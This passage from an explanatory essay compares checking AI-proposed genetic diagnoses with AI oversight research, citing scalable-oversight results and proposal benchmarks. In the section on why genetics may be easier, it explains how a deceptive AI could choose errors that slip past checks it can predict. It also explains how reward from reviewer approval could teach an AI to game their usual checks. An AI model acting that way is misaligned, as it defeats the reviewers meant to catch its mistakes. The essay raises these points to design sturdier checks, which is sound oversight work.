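Most proposals are specific, because they name a change at one position in the DNA. But a diagnosis also implies that no other explanation fits better, which is much harder to check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. A person who hears only "Alaska" cannot tell whether a better destination exists, but can compare it with Bali once somebody suggests Bali. In their notation, a simple check asks whether there is an answer x that passes, while a comparison asks whether there is an x that beats every rival y:

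∃x H(q, x) compared with ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

where q is the question and H is the human's judgement. DeepRare's habit of naming a close mimic of the true disease is a failure of the comparison. Its answer can pass every simple check until somebody names the right disease.

Whether a test exists depends partly on researchers' earlier work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that checking becomes much faster after someone prepares an answer key or a good set of test cases. Multiplexed assays do this for a few genes, and other fields could do the same where they can list the possible answers in advance.

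Independence is easiest to secure with physical evidence that the AI has never had, such as a new relative's DNA.

Of the four conditions, genetics is weakest on the requirement that a wrong answer must fail the test. Most tests check for something that must be true if the diagnosis is right, such as the patient carrying the variant or the protein being damaged. A variant can pass both tests and still not explain the illness, as happened with the *G6PD* variant in the immune study.

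A rough calculation shows how strict the checks have to be. The Boston model produced between 40 and 125 candidates for each diagnosis. If one candidate in 80 is right, the odds against a randomly chosen one are 79 to 1. Reaching 90% certainty, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour, requires evidence that multiplies the odds in the candidate's favour by about 700. A check that passes every right candidate and a fifth of the wrong ones multiplies them by only 5. Four such checks would raise the probability to about 89% if their errors were unrelated.

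### Mathematical proofs and research proposals

Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with tools such as Lean, and that programmers check AI-written code with unit tests. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and rules, so people can rely on a proof they can't follow. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

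Unit tests are a closer comparison for genetics. They run the code on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Similarly, a diagnosis can be wrong even if the variant passes RNA, protein and family tests.

At the other extreme, some questions have only expert opinion to go on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. The final benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues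 estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77%, and the best model chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time.

Agreement between researchers doesn't establish that they are accurate. If one proposal in each pair were better and each researcher picked it with probability p, independently of the others, two researchers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief about what makes good research, they could agree just as often and be right much less.

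Laboratories that classify variants also disagree, and discussion helps them too, but a later experiment or a second patient can show which laboratory was right. Research proposals rarely get such a test because most rejected ones are never carried out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, but this only shows what people chose to do, which may not be what would have worked best. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judges by how well a proposal reads would therefore overrate the AI proposals.

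When Anthropic assigned AI agents to alignment research in 2026, it considered how hard their work would be to check and gave them failures for which an objective benchmark could show whether a fix worked. The company considers this work comparatively safe to automate, because flawed human judgement can let errors through on tasks that are hard to supervise. Most diagnoses of known diseases are more like these benchmark problems than the proposals in TASTE. A newly proposed disease gene is at first more like the proposals, but becomes easier to check as evidence accumulates.

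### Why genetics may be an easier case

Much of the research on scalable oversight assumes that the AI may be trying to deceive its supervisor, whereas genetics teams assume only that it makes mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often a chain of trusted models could oversee a stronger, untrusted one. It measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about 91% of the time. At that gap, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of debates but less than 14% of the time in each of three other games, one of which involved finding hidden faults in code.

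A deceptive AI is more dangerous than one that makes honest mistakes because it can choose errors that will pass the checks. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of harmless variants. An AI that makes random mistakes gets a wrong variant past it 5% of the time. An AI that can predict the check's result and choose among 75 harmless variants has a 98% chance of finding at least one that passes.

The same thing can happen without intent to deceive. If developers train an AI to produce proposals that reviewers accept, it may learn to choose variants that look good on the reviewers' usual checks. The AI can predict a computer score or a family comparison from data it already has, but it cannot reliably predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Other fields could therefore withhold some evidence from the AI and use that evidence only to check its proposals.

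Genetic answers are also short. The Boston model usually listed two to six possible variants per case, whereas one AI-assisted software task may involve hundreds of changes. Geneticists can split a diagnosis into separate questions about the variant, the protein, the family and the gene, much as Christiano and colleagues proposed for hard tasks in general. But geneticists took years to agree on those questions and on how much each answer should count. A field without such a scheme would have to develop one and avoid counting the same fact under two questions.

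Errors of omission are a problem in every field because reviewers examine only the answers they receive. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies language models that write answer keys, scoring guides and software tests. A model may be good at judging a given answer and still leave acceptable answers off its list, and every later check that relies on the list will have the same gap. Gene panels have the same weakness, and they caused most of the missed diagnoses in the Northern Irish review.

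The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues more broadly against relying on checks. It says that most household goods have flaws that buyers never notice because they don't know what to look for, and that the same is likely to be true of work people delegate to AI. One reader replied that a buyer doesn't need the best possible product, only one worth having. That is a fair answer for a refrigerator but less so for a diagnosis, because mistaking one disease for a similar one can lead to the wrong treatment and the wrong tests for relatives.

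Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. If one finds *a* items, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the estimated total is *ab* / *c*. In the immune study, the analysts found ten possibly relevant variants and the AI tools found nine, with four in common. The estimated total is 10 × 9 / 4, or about 22, so both may have missed about seven beyond the 15 they found between them. The formula assumes the searches are independent. If they tend to miss the same variants, the true total is higher.

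Confirmation can also take years, which makes it hard for reviewers to learn from their mistakes. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher whom Spichak (2026) quotes, says people find it especially difficult to learn from poor and uncertain evidence, as in rare disease. The VUS class in genetics is a useful safeguard because it lets a team keep a proposal on file without acting on it or rejecting it. Other fields could adopt such a class for AI answers, but it works only when a decision can wait, which rules out cases such as a company that has to decide today whether to release a piece of software.

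### More proposals than anyone can test

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

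The Boston figures suggest that genetics could have the same problem. At six to ten minutes per case, the model needed about 38 to 63 hours for all 376 cases. If each of its 750 to 2,250 candidates took the 80 minutes that Murugan gives for a hard variant, expert review would take 1,000 to 3,000 hours, or 56 to 167 hours per diagnosis. The real figure is probably much lower because reviewers can dismiss many candidates quickly, but a faster model would not reduce the review time.

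A team can save time by choosing carefully which test to run first. In an invented example, testing the parents takes 1 unit of time and rules out 90% of wrong proposals, while an RNA test takes 10 units and rules out half. Checking a wrong proposal then takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units if the team tests the parents first, and 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 units if it starts with the RNA test.

Proposals that are cheap to test usually concern known genes and families whose DNA is available, so the team could often have found those answers itself with more time. Proposals involving new disease genes need the slowest and most expensive tests, so this ordering will tend to leave them until last, even though these are where an AI might contribute the most. A hospital could reserve part of its testing budget for them.

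Under pressure, reviewers may also approve proposals they do not understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI-assisted work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they cannot, development of that work stops until they can. A hospital could audit its genetic reports this way. If the people who signed the reports could not explain the reasoning in 10% of them, a random audit of 20 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The audit would test understanding rather than correctness, because the experts who blamed harmless heart variants could probably have explained their reasons well.

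### Patients who run their own reanalysis

Many laboratories reanalyse a patient's data only once or not at all, according to The Pathologist, but patients who have a copy of their results can now give them to a chatbot to reanalyse. In the *NEJM AI* editorial *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*, Finlayson and Rehm expect patient-led reanalysis to become increasingly common and propose frameworks for privacy, data sharing and accredited clinical interpretation, according to a summary in the National Society of Genetic Counselors newsletter *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 10*.

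Accrediting the interpretation makes sense because the checks on a variant do not depend on who proposed it. A laboratory can test a variant that a patient found with a chatbot exactly as it would test one that a colleague suggested. Patients would remain free to search, and qualified people would decide what the result meant.

The newsletter's summary says that the AI found diagnoses in about 4.8% of unsolved cases "with minimal expert input". But OpenAI stresses that every result in the study went through expert review and clinical confirmation. It also warns that the study is not evidence that patients should use its models to diagnose disease.

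The phrase is defensible only if it refers to the few minutes when the model read a file and listed candidates. Specialists prepared the files and checked the candidates, and the 4.8% counts only diagnoses that passed those checks. A patient who repeats only the model's part should expect a list of mostly wrong candidates, not a 4.8% chance of a finished diagnosis.

In the study, the Boston team removed identifying details and kept protected health information within approved systems, but a patient who uploads a genome to a consumer service may do neither. The upload also reveals information about relatives, who share much of the patient's DNA and may not have consented.

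The demand for interpretation could be large. If 100,000 patients each brought two proposals to a clinic, and each proposal took 80 minutes to review, the reviews would keep about 150 specialists busy full-time for a year. Clinics would need a quick first check, perhaps one that rejects variants that are too common or don't fit the inheritance pattern, before a specialist reads the chatbot's argument.

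Accreditation would not help a patient whose chatbot finds nothing. Without a proposed diagnosis to interpret, that patient may never contact a clinic, even if the cause is a deletion or a repeated stretch of DNA missing from the file.
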